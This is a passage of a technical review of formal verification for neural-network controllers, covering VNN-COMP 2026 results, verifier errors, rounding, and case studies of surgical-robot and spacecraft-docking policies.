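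Verifiers can sometimes find faults in networks that are too difficult to prove correct. In the traffic-sign benchmark, the tools found counterexamples but did not prove any properties. In an additional track, four tools found counterexamples for all six instances involving a Collins Aerospace network with about 1.2 million inputs. Engineers could use verifiers this way on perception networks, but a search that found no fault would not guarantee that none exists.

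### What a solved instance means

The 18 proofs for VGGNet16, like most proofs about image classifiers, cover only slight changes to a few photographs, and any other photograph needs a new proof.

MetaRoom comes closer to robotics, because its properties describe a moving camera. But the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 mm forward or backward, or 0.00025 degrees to either side. Covering 1 mm of travel and 1 degree of rotation with ranges this small would take 50 × 2,000 = 100,000 proofs for each view of each object. An endoscope in a patient moves much farther, and the tissue in front of it also moves.

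Some proposers also simplified the networks to make them easier to verify. The transformers have only two or three layers and correctly classify about 60% of small photographs in a ten-class task. For an object-detection benchmark, the proposers replaced the main part of a well-known detector with a much smaller network that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. A hospital or space mission would have to use a similarly simplified network or expect worse results from the verifier.

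Another benchmark comes from the taxiing-aircraft study, in which ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues' verifiers left most of the error margins unsettled. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 60 instances within time limits averaging 15 minutes. Better tools may explain some of the difference, but 60 instances are too few to show that the whole problem is now solvable.

The choice of instances can also make verifiers look worse than they are. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a simple relaxation could already verify. For a newer benchmark, the proposer first ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 properties of six image classifiers. α,β-CROWN settled 95% of them and timed out on the rest. He then chose 60 instances, of which 30% had timed out and another 30% had taken more than 100 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 63% of these.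 The classifiers had gone through certified training, however, and it would probably settle a much smaller share of properties for ordinary classifiers.

A project can also allow more time than the competition. A team with one docking policy could run a verifier for a month, but the number of cases grows exponentially, so the extra time may produce few additional proofs.

Expertise probably makes a larger difference. The teams choose the settings for their own tools, and many benchmarks return year after year. To see what a non-expert could achieve, one organiser entered SuperSimple, a basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%, and gave 14 wrong verdicts. It solved half of the ACAS Xu instances, while three other tools each solved all of them.

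Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the format that Cordeiro and colleagues had criticised, appeared in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, it has a formal grammar and allows several networks and nonlinear conditions. Engineers can now state, for example, that the distance input of the tissue-retraction policy must agree with its two position inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances of a new benchmark with nonlinear requirements for a car's cruise control, and two other tools solved 49.

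None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe comes from surgery or spaceflight. The benchmarks closest in size to a policy that controls a spacecraft or surgical instrument are ACAS Xu and the control certificates, and the best tools solved every instance of both.

### Closed-loop problems

VNN-COMP tests closed-loop safety only indirectly, through certificates. Each instance in the cersyve benchmark combines the certificate, the policy and the physics in one network, and verifiers must determine whether the safety conditions hold for every state in a bounded region. Three tools solved all 12 instances. The systems have two to six state variables, and six are enough to describe a docking spacecraft's position and velocity, but not its attitude as well.

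In a second benchmark, verifiers check whether a Lyapunov function proves that a small four-rotor drone is stable. α,β-CROWN and one other tool solved all 80 instances, averaging less than 30 seconds per instance. PyRAT, which came third overall, solved eight. An engineer who tried PyRAT first might conclude that the problem was beyond current methods. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations with a small network that approximates them, so a proof for the real drone would also have to cover the approximation error.

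Another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, tests reachable-set methods directly. Its neural-network category covers networks that steer a machine whose motion follows differential equations (Cordeiro and colleagues). In the 2025 edition, five tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The JuliaReach team published a software package, *ARCH2025 AINNCS*, so that others could repeat its runs, and the package lists two hours as the maximum time the full set should take. Computing time is therefore not a major obstacle for the kind of closed-loop problems this tool handles.

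Few people build such tools, so a spacecraft or surgical project would have few places to find expert help. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, has 13 authors, eight of whom also belong to teams that entered VNN-COMP in 2026.

Larger networks in a control loop need different certificates. One approach searches for a certificate by solving an optimisation problem over matrices whose size usually grows with the total number of units in the network. The small-gain test takes less computation and uses only one number from the network, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. That factor is 0.5 both for the policy that corrects half of an instrument tip's error and for a policy that pushes the tip away by half of its error, so the test can't show that the tip approaches its target.

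Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, propose a compromise that keeps some of the network's structure but uses matrices whose size depends on the widths of the last two layers, not on depth. For a network with ten layers of 1,000 units, the size depends on 2,000 units instead of 10,000. The certificate shows that any two motions of the system converge, or that disturbances have a limited effect. It assumes that the machine is linear apart from the network and some uncertain components whose behaviour meets known constraints. These assumptions may roughly hold for a spacecraft close to its docking target, but not for tissue that tears.

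### Wrong verdicts

Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 gave at least one verdict that the organisers counted as wrong:

| Tool | Wrong verdicts | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The count includes missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. False proofs are more dangerous and much harder to notice than invalid counterexamples, which waste time but which anyone can expose by running the network once.

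The organisers can't check a claimed proof in the same way. They accept it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so the table may miss some false proofs. SobolBox, for example, samples the network, searches for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, but SobolBox received full marks on the taxiing-aircraft benchmark, the same score as tools that compute real bounds. In 2025, the organisers counted 55 of its verdicts as wrong under the stricter check on counterexamples.

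The results on the transformer benchmark raise a similar doubt. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, and α,β-CROWN for 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it gave ten wrong verdicts on other benchmarks, and nobody has independently confirmed its 77 additional proofs.

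Two benchmarks address this problem more directly. One translates logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. The other, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. On its 60 instances, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong verdicts and α,β-CROWN gave one. The problems are artificial, but a rare fault in a surgical policy would be hidden in much the same way.

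A language model wrote most of vibecheck, one of the five tools without a recorded error. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 instances and came second with 2,279 of a possible 2,400 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344. Their university's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh. Bak has worked on verifiers for years and is also one of the competition's organisers, so a hospital's software team shouldn't expect to repeat this. Still, programming a fast verifier is clearly a smaller obstacle than it was.

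Competition results do not establish that a verifier's code is correct. By the $3/n$ rule, 3,108 verdicts without an error would still allow an error rate of about 0.1%, and the organisers may not have detected every error. The same limit applies to hand-written verifiers. A project that turns to proof because testing is insufficient would then depend on a tool whose own correctness is judged by testing.

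With proof checking, the verifier records every case and the calculation that settles it, and a separate program, small enough for people to examine closely, confirms each step. The project then needs to trust only the checker, regardless of who or what wrote the verifier. The record grows with the number of cases, so a proof with as many splits as Reluplex needed for ACAS Xu would be very long. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and the 2026 report both name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal, but neither edition of the competition required them.

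### Rounding on the deployed processor

Proof checking doesn't account for the difference between exact arithmetic in the proof and rounded arithmetic on the machine. Suppose a unit has to add 100,000,000 and 1 and then subtract 100,000,000. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are 8 apart, so the processor rounds the first sum back to 100,000,000 and ends with 0. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. Trained networks rarely contain values this extreme, but their sums have smaller errors of the same kind.

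The organisers ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the competition twice, once accepting only exact violations and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of wrong verdicts rose from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. Many of these verdicts may have been correct proofs of properties that hold by less than a millionth, since the tolerance counts such properties as violated.

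For 2026, the organisers standardised the software that recomputes each output and decided that a counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance. This makes the scores reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference calculation is rounded and that borderline verdicts could still change with the details of execution. PyRAT's developers say that their tool's bounds account for rounding on ordinary processors, but they don't make the same claim for graphics processors, on which the fastest tools depend.

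A spacecraft's flight computer adds another set of rounding errors, because it is unlikely to match the machine that ran the verifier. Engineers can leave room for these errors by proving a stricter property than they need. If a docking craft must stay below 0.2 m/s, they can prove that it stays below 0.199 m/s. They must also show that the rounding errors in the verifier and on board together never exceed the 0.001 m/s difference. For a small policy with moderate weights, the errors should normally be far smaller than this margin, so the extra proof is probably manageable. It is harder for a deep perception network, where each layer passes its errors on to the next.

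## Experiments on surgical robot policies

None of the competition benchmarks comes from surgery, so the evidence on surgical policies comes from a few research papers, many of them from the University of Verona in Italy. The most detailed is Pore and colleagues' 2021 study of tissue retraction. They describe its method as one of the first efforts to adapt formal analysis to reinforcement learning.

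### Lifting fat from a kidney

The policy first brings the instrument tip to the tumour with the gripper open. Once the gripper has closed on the fat, the policy lifts the fat to a fixed position so that a camera can see the tumour underneath. Seven of the policy's eight inputs are continuous, and the eighth is the state of the gripper.

Pore and colleagues trained two main versions of the policy in a simulator with deformable fat. Both earned more reward the closer the tip came to its target. One version also lost reward whenever the tip left a safe workspace or the arm touched an organ. Both learned the task in about 800 rounds of 2,000 steps each.

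The researchers then wrote 11 properties, each covering one side of the workspace in one phase. They left out the upper limit on one axis during the approach because there is nothing to hit in that direction. The limits protect hard structures but ignore contact with soft tissue near the tumour, so a policy could satisfy all 11 properties and still tear that tissue. The properties also cover only the tip, although the rest of the arm can hit an organ.

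### Splitting the input range

The tool computes lower and upper bounds on each action's score over a box of inputs. If the upper bound for "left" is below the lower bound for some other action, the policy never chooses "left" in that box, so the property holds there. If the lower bound for "left" is above the upper bound for every other action, the policy always chooses "left" and the property fails throughout the box. Otherwise, the tool splits the box into smaller ones and repeats the computation on each.

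Take an invented policy with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two actions:

$$y_{\text{left}} = x, \qquad y_{\text{stay}} = 0.3 + 0.5x$$

The policy should never choose "left", but it does so whenever $x$ is above 0.6. Over the whole range, the score for "left" lies between 0 and 1 and the score for "stay" between 0.3 and 0.8, so the tool can't decide. Smaller pieces give it more to work with:

| Width of each piece | Proved safe | Shown to fail | Undecided |
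|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 1/8 | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 1/16 | 50% | 31.25% | 18.75% |

The share shown to fail approaches the true figure of 40%. Pore and colleagues call this share the violation rate, meaning the percentage of the input range, by volume, where the policy breaks the property. An ordinary verifier would stop at the first counterexample and report only that the property is false.

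In the example, one piece always contains the crossing point at 0.6 and stays undecided however small it gets, so the splitting would never end. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, describes a tool called ProVe that uses the same method but stops at a chosen precision. For a wheeled robot, they used the precision of its laser scanner, since finer differences never reach the network. The worst-case time and memory grow exponentially with the precision.

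Pore and colleagues report neither the size of their network nor how long verification took, so it is hard to tell from their study how verification time would grow with a larger policy. The ProVe paper gives some idea of the time involved. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, ProVe took an average of 340 seconds to verify the most time-consuming of 15 ACAS Xu properties, compared with 5.4 hours for an older verifier called Neurify. ProVe was slower than Neurify on some easy properties because it first has to load everything into the graphics card's memory. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, two fewer than the surgical policy, so these times may not carry over. Still, Pore and colleagues would probably have mentioned it if verifying their policy had taken weeks.

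### What the tool found

The table gives violation rates for the two main versions and for a third policy, which Pore and colleagues trained with penalties for only three of the limits, all in the approach phase.

| Limit | All penalties | No penalties | Three penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x (spine side) | 24.4% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Approach, upper x | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Approach, lower z | 9.4% | 61.5% | 0.0% |
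| Approach, upper z | 0.0% | 29.8% | 100.0% |
| Lifting, lower x | 0.0% | 11.3% | 10.5% |
| Lifting, upper x | 0.0% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| Lifting, lower y | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Lifting, upper y | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| Each of the other three limits | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean of all 11 | 3.07% | 27.02% | 14.52% |

Penalties clearly help. They also cost almost nothing in performance: from 25 starting positions, the policy with all the penalties exposed an average of 0.41 of the tumour, and the policy without them 0.42. (Neither figure is impressive. Both policies did badly when they started near the place where the fat is attached.)

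The penalised policy kept nine of the 11 limits and did worst on the spine side, where a mistake could be among the most harmful. This uneven performance is the most important result, and the mean of 3.07% obscures it. Each of the nine zeros is a proof only if it is exact, not rounded from, say, 0.04%, so a safety case would need to establish which are exact.

The third policy never breaks the spine-side limit, so a network can learn to respect it. But this policy always breaks one of the limits it wasn't trained on. Pore and colleagues suggest that training may satisfy some limits at the expense of others. Two of the violation rates they list for limits used in training are 14.3% and 1.6%, although they write that policies trained on part of the set show no violations of those limits. A copy of the fully penalised policy taken halfway through training had a mean violation rate of 39.31%,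 which is worse than with no penalties at all. The paper gives one set of rates for each kind of training, so it is hard to judge how much they would vary if the researchers trained again.

The verifier returned a result for the spine side, which was that the policy is unsafe, so none of these problems come from a lack of computing power.

### Why the violation rate is not a probability

Both papers describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of failure. This is wrong in general, because a robot doesn't visit all parts of the input range equally often.

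A policy's violation rate is the share of the input volume in which it gives a dangerous command. It is an upper bound on the share of steps with dangerous commands only if the unsafe part's share of the robot's steps is no larger than its share of the volume. For example, a policy might steer towards the spine in 3% of the input range. If a patient's tumour lies close to the spine, the robot might spend 40% of its steps in that 3% and give a dangerous command in every one of them. Another policy might have a violation rate of 30% and never give a dangerous command, because the robot never enters the unsafe part.

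Pore and colleagues offer evidence that this holds for their policy. They recorded the states it passed through in 1,000 simulated runs and found that it rarely reached one that causes a violation. But they don't say how rarely, and the result depends on the simulated anatomy and starting positions. ProVe's developers support their claim similarly, with a plot of 10,000 runs of a simple balancing task. Both arguments for safety rest on simulation, which the proof was supposed to improve on.

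A deeper problem with using volume is that the seventh continuous input, the distance between tip and target, is determined by the other six (their coordinates). The states that can occur therefore fill none of the seven-dimensional volume, just as a line fills none of a square. In an invented example, a policy has two inputs, the tip's position $x$ and its distance from a target at 0. These are always equal, so only points on the diagonal of the square of possible inputs can occur. If the policy breaks the property only when the two inputs differ by less than 0.01, the violation rate is about 2%, yet the robot breaks the property at every step. If the policy instead breaks the property everywhere outside that strip, the violation rate is about 98%, yet the robot never breaks it.

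A violation rate of exactly zero doesn't have this weakness, since a property that holds for every input in the box also holds for the possible ones. So the nine zeros, if exact, mean that there are no violations in the states in the box that the robot can reach, while the 24.4% could correspond to almost any share of those states.

The violation rate may still be useful for ranking policies of the same design. Corsi and colleagues compared six collision-avoidance networks that performed equally well in training. They estimated each network's collision rate by comparing its advice with the correct advice in a set of dangerous encounters. As the violation rate fell from about 50% to 5%, the estimated collision rate fell from 14.21% to 0.72%. A seventh network satisfied all 15 standard properties but had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%, so those properties don't rule out collisions either.

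The list of unsafe boxes is arguably more useful than the violation rate. For an industrial robot arm with nine inputs, Corsi and colleagues suggest checking before each movement whether the current input is in one of the boxes. With their best policies, the check took less than 0.01 seconds, about as long as the arm needs for a 2-degree step. For a policy with a violation rate of about 12%, it took around 1.02 seconds, which is far too slow. Pore and colleagues plan to run their own verifier during operation to prevent undesirable actions.

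### From the simulator to a patient

Each of the 11 properties in the tissue-retraction study concerns only a single step, and protects the patient only if the arm moves as commanded and the preoperative scans are accurate. Pore (2023) acknowledges in *Surgical Subtask Automation for Intraluminal Procedures using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that surgeons may have to pull tissue aside because they don't yet know where the target is.

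His thesis also describes separate, unverified retraction policies that ran on a real da Vinci research robot with an artificial kidney. One used reinforcement learning alone and exposed an average of 0.38 of the tumour. The other also learned from 35 recorded expert demonstrations and exposed 0.90. For the weaker policy, the researchers avoided starting positions near the attachment to avoid tearing the tissue. A team that wanted a useful robot would naturally begin with the stronger policy and would then have to verify it as it is.

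### Colonoscopy: three policies out of 300

Two years later, some of the same researchers trained policies to steer a capsule 36 mm long through a simulated colon, a task that normally depends on a camera (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*). Because verifying a network that takes images can require a great deal of computation, they divided each image into a grid of 4 by 4 squares and gave the policy only the average brightness of each square. The policy therefore has 16 inputs. Its five actions are to turn up, down, left or right, or to go straight.

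The simplification works because brightness carries much of the information the task needs. The open passage ahead looks dark, while a nearby wall reflects the light and looks bright. The researchers wrote four properties, one for each side of the image. If the squares along one side have a brightness between 0.8 and 1, the policy must not turn towards that side. They report that the policies navigate as well as the best existing methods, so simplifying the design to make verification practical caused no obvious loss in performance.

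They trained 5,000 policies on the most difficult of four colon models, kept the 300 that reached the end most often, and ran a verifier called VeriNet on each. Three policies satisfied all four properties. This is a sensible way to use a verifier because faulty networks can be discarded instead of repaired. However, it requires training that takes little compute, since this search produced only one safe policy for every 1,667 trained. The results also show that a high success rate is weak evidence of safety, since 297 of the 300 policies chosen for their success rate violated at least one property.

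The guarantees for the three policies are narrower than the researchers' description of them as "entirely safe". The properties treat squares with a brightness of up to 0.6 as clear and squares above 0.8 as wall, so none of them covers an image that contains a square with a brightness of 0.7. The properties also don't prevent a head-on collision, because the capsule moves forward at 3 mm/s whichever action the policy chooses. Finally, they use brightness as a substitute for distance, so if fluid on the lens darkens the image of a nearby wall, the policy may turn into it without violating any property.

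Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, had already used the same kind of selection on a small wheeled robot. They went further by looking for faults that take several steps to appear, such as a robot turning left and right forever without reaching its target. They also ran policies on the physical robot and confirmed that those the verifier had flagged did misbehave.

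The networks are tiny, with nine inputs and two layers of 16 ReLUs. Verifying a property over several steps requires a copy of the network for each step, so ten steps would involve 320 ReLUs, slightly more than one ACAS Xu network. It also requires a description of how the robot's action changes its next input at each step. This is simple geometry for a wheeled robot that turns on the spot, but it would require a tissue model for the fat over a kidney. The two surgical studies avoid this problem by verifying one step at a time.

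### Counting unsafe inputs exactly

After 2021, the Verona group and its collaborators worked mainly on computing the violation rate for larger networks. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2024) explain in *Formal Verification of DNN for Safety of Robotics Operation* why finding the exact rate takes so much computation. A verifier that looks for a counterexample can stop when it finds one, but a program that counts the unsafe inputs has to resolve every branch of the search.

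The counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions exist, where a computer can check each proposed solution quickly. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, and often seems to be much harder. According to Marzari and colleagues, exact counting becomes unmanageable even for a moderately small network with five inputs. If a program has to halve each of the five input ranges 12 times, the worst case has $2^{60}$ boxes, or about $10^{18}$. Their tool uses linear relaxation to avoid some of the splits and a graphics card to check many boxes at once. This extends the range of feasible networks, but the growth is still exponential.

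CountingProVe avoids this by counting exactly in only a small part of the range. It repeatedly cuts the range in two and keeps one part, using random samples to choose cuts that leave about the same volume of unsafe inputs on each side. After $s$ cuts, it measures the unsafe volume exactly in the remaining box and multiplies it by $2^s$. For example, if the unsafe inputs in the box left after ten cuts fill 0.00003 of the original range, the estimate for the whole range is 1,024 times that, or about 3%. Because the samples never balance the two sides perfectly, the program guarantees its result only with a stated probability.

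*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues) addresses the related problem of listing all the regions where the property holds. A robot could use such a list to recognise when it is in a safe region. This problem is also #P-hard, and here too the researchers accept a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of with certainty.

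### Sampling instead of proof

The simplest approximation is to pick random inputs, run the network on each and count the violations. The $3/n$ rule applies here as it does to trials, but a small network can process 3 million inputs in seconds. The required number of samples is the same for a network with seven input variables as for one with 150,000, so sampling avoids the growth in computing time that limits exact methods.

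However, sampling can miss very small violation rates, as Marzari and colleagues note. Suppose a fault resembles the spike in the earlier toy network and is 0.02 wide in each of seven inputs that range from 0 to 1. It fills $0.02^7$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{-12}$, of the input space. The chance that 3 million random samples hit it even once is about four in a million, whereas a complete verifier would eventually find it.

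A small violation rate, even when estimated with high confidence, is still the share of the sampled volume where violations occur. Sampling realistic states would be more informative, but it requires knowing which states are realistic. According to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), statistical checking handles complicated systems better than formal verification but depends strongly on the conditions chosen for sampling.

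Work in Verona is also moving towards probabilistic methods. Marzari's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (February 2026), brings together the work on counting and listing unsafe regions and adds a method that tightens linear relaxation with probabilistic bounds. Probabilistic results can be good evidence, but they aren't formal verification in the strict sense because they have a small probability of being wrong. The thesis also presents a way to collect safety properties automatically during training, which would reduce dependence on handwritten rules. Its surgical example is again colonoscopy navigation.

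Few other groups seem to have followed, judging by how rarely the 2026 review by Shahid and colleagues found formal verification in surgical studies.

### A hand-written algorithm for skull-base surgery

The oldest relevant proof concerns software with no learned component. *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm for a Surgical Robot* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) examines a robot for skull-base surgery, in which surgeons remove bone close to nerves and arteries. The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together. The control algorithm lets the surgeon move it freely in the safe area but resists movement towards preset boundaries.

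Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that the original algorithm was in general unsafe and described exactly what could go wrong. They then designed a new one and produced a machine-checked proof that it is safe for all possible inputs.

A simplified version shows why such a proof is feasible. Let $d$ be the tool's distance from a flat boundary, and suppose the algorithm never lets the tool approach faster than $k$ times that distance, where $k$ is a positive constant. Then

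$$\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}t} \ge -k\,d \quad\Rightarrow\quad d(t) \ge d(0)\,e^{-kt} > 0$$

The tool slows down as it approaches the boundary and never reaches it. This one-line argument holds for every value of $k$, starting distance and way the surgeon might push, for as long as the operation lasts, so no verifier has to split the possibilities into boxes.

Such rules can still fail in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, two boundaries might meet at an angle of 45 degrees, one level and one sloping, with the tool in the wedge between them. The surgeon pushes towards the corner at 10 mm/s, parallel to the sloping boundary. An algorithm that checks the sloping boundary first leaves this motion unchanged. It then checks the level boundary and removes the downward part of the motion. The remaining motion is horizontal at about 7 mm/s, which carries the tool towards the sloping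 boundary at 5 mm/s. Once engineers see this, they can change the rule to handle both boundaries together, whereas a counterexample from a trained network doesn't show them what to change.

The hand-written algorithm was easier to verify mainly because people had designed it around a reason why it should be safe, and a proof can follow that reason. A trained network has thousands of weights and no stated reason why it should be safe. The property also concerned a tool and fixed boundaries, so nobody had to model how tissue deforms. But this kind of proof requires specialists who know how to guide the proof software, whereas a network verifier runs automatically once engineers have written the property. Neither kind of proof protects the nerve if the boundaries are in the wrong place relative to the patient.

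The skull-base proof allows for any push, so it holds whether the push comes from a surgeon or a neural network. Similarly, in tissue retraction, a line of ordinary code that ignores the command "left" at the boundary would enforce the spine-side limit for any policy, including the one that breaks it in 24.4% of the input range. If a policy keeps outputting "left", this filter will leave the arm stuck at the boundary, perhaps with fat in its gripper. But for limits this simple, a surgical project would have little reason to verify the network itself, even if verification were instant.

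## Experiments on spacecraft control networks

A filter that ignores the command "left" protects a patient because the surgical arm stops when no command reaches it. A spacecraft, however, keeps drifting without commands, so a useful proof about its policy has to cover the whole motion. Researchers have attempted such proofs mainly for docking, which has few state variables and well-understood physics.

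### The docking problem

One satellite, the deputy, has to reach another, the chief, and arrive slowly. In the two-dimensional version, both stay in the plane of the chief's orbit. The state consists of four numbers: the deputy's distance $x$ from the chief in the direction away from Earth, its distance $y$ ahead of the chief along the orbit, and the velocities $\dot x$ and $\dot y$. The Clohessy–Wiltshire equations give the relative motion when the two craft are close together:

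$$\ddot x = 2n\dot y + 3n^2x + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot y = -2n\dot x + \frac{F_y}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the deputy's mass (12 kg), $F_x$ and $F_y$ are the thrusts (between −1 and 1 newton each), and $n$ is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth (0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit about every 102 minutes). The term $3n^2x$ appears because gravity weakens with height, so a deputy above the chief tends to drift further up. The terms with $2n$ appear because the axes turn with the orbit.

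At short range, these orbital effects are tiny compared with the thrust. Ten metres above the chief, the acceleration $3n^2x$ is about 0.00003 m/s², while full thrust on one axis gives 0.083 m/s², over 2,000 times as much. Without thrust, the deputy therefore moves in a nearly straight line at nearly constant speed.

The equations are linear, so if the thrust stays constant during each step, the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the current state and the thrust. A ReLU policy combined with this physics is therefore still piecewise linear, and a network verifier can handle the two together without approximating the physics.

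The deputy must also keep to a speed limit that falls as it approaches. If $v$ is its speed in metres per second and $r$ its distance from the chief in metres, the rule is

$$v \le 0.2 + 2nr$$

The limit is therefore 0.51 m/s at 150 m, 0.22 m/s at 10 m and 0.20 m/s at the chief itself.

### Policies that dock but go too fast

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that a learned policy always docks and never breaks this limit. Their paper, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, comes from Stanford, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, the IT University of Copenhagen, Google and GE Aerospace Research. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research partly funded the work.

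They first trained networks of several sizes with ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated each on 4,000 random starts within 10 m of the chief on each axis. Each run lasted at most 2,000 steps.

| Units in each hidden layer | Safe runs | Runs that docked | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
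| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Even a network with 16 ReLUs docked easily, but staying within the safety limits was harder. Three seconds of full thrust on one axis takes the deputy spacecraft from rest to 0.25 m/s, which is already too fast near the chief spacecraft. The smallest network had no safety violations but rarely reached the chief.

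Mandal and colleagues conclude that safety isn't robust even for large networks. The largest one broke the rules in 8% of its runs, but both networks with 64 units per layer stayed safe in every run. Safety doesn't rise or fall steadily with size, so much of the variation may come from chance in training. A team that relied on simulation alone would pick the 64-by-64 network. By the $3/n$ rule, its 4,000 clean runs would put an upper bound of about 0.08% on its failure rate, if its 100% safety rate is exact.

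### Why the simpler methods failed

The most direct way to prove that the deputy docks is to verify a chain with one copy of the network per step, as in the study of the wheeled robot. Docking takes at least 50 steps on average, so even for a policy with two layers of 20 ReLUs, the chain would contain 2,000 ReLUs, and some starts take longer than average. Mandal and colleagues judged this approach unlikely to work even with the best verifiers.

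Induction over a few steps avoids the long chain. If a verifier could show that from any state, the deputy is at least 1 cm closer to the chief five steps later, repeating the argument would prove that it docks. The verifier would need only five copies of the network. But the policies often approached in spirals, so the distance did not fall steadily. Counterexamples clustered where the deputy was already lined up with the chief on one axis, because from there it needed elaborate manoeuvres to finish the approach.

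The researchers also divided the possible states into a grid of cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could lead to the second. If no chain of arrows from a starting cell leaves the grid or revisits a cell, the deputy must eventually dock. There were always loops, even with small cells, mainly at speeds near zero. This can happen because a deputy that moves forward by 1 cm per step may still be in the same 10 cm cell after the step. The grid then has an arrow from that cell back to itself, although the real craft would leave it after a few more steps. A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), describes several other reachability-based approaches that also failed to give the guarantees the team wanted.

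### One certificate for both properties

Mandal and colleagues therefore trained a certificate that covers safety and docking together. With $I$ for the starting states, $D$ for the dangerous states, $G$ for the docking region, and $F$ and $u$ for the physics and the policy, the function $V$ has to satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
x \in I &\;\Rightarrow\; V(x) \le 1\\
x \in D &\;\Rightarrow\; V(x) \ge 1.00001\\
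x \notin G \text{ and } V(x) \le 1 &\;\Rightarrow\; V\big(F(x,u(x))\big) \le V(x) - 0.0000001
\end{aligned}
$$

The deputy starts with $V$ at 1 or less, and every step lowers $V$, so the deputy can't enter a dangerous state. Since $V$ has a lowest value, it can't keep falling forever, and it stops falling only when the deputy reaches the docking region.

The policy had two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each, and the certificate had two of 30 each. To check the third condition, the verifier has to evaluate the certificate twice, before and after the step, and the policy once in between. This makes 160 ReLUs in total, well below the 300 in one ACAS Xu network. The researchers chose the smallest networks for which the training cycle finished in a reasonable time.

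They also made many concessions to the verifier:

- The original Air Force policy had 256 units per layer, so reducing this to 20 cut the number of weights and constants from roughly 68,000 to 562.
- ReLUs replaced the smoothly curved tanh units of the original.
- The policy no longer received its speed and the current speed limit as inputs, because both depend nonlinearly on the state.
- The starting distance in the initial training fell from 150 m to 5 m.
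- The reward measured distance as $|x| + |y|$ instead of the straight-line distance, and the researchers adjusted it to discourage spirals.

Computing $v$ and $r$ from the state takes square roots, so the researchers replaced the speed limit with linear conditions, which in effect replace the circle of allowed velocities with a polygon inside it. The proof remains sound because the new limit is slightly stricter than the original. Similarly, they replaced the round docking region, 1 m across, with a 0.7 m square that fits inside it.

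The researchers retrained the policy along with the certificate in the usual cycle of fitting, verifying and adding counterexamples, using the Marabou verifier. Whenever Marabou found a counterexample, they added several points around it so that the networks would learn from the surrounding region and not just one state.

### Results in hours

An ordinary certificate rarely worked. Mandal and colleagues then made two improvements. One was a "filtered" certificate, in which a few lines of code set $V$ to −10 in the docking region and 1.2 in dangerous states, and the network supplies $V$ only for the remaining states. The second condition then holds automatically, and the network has less to learn.

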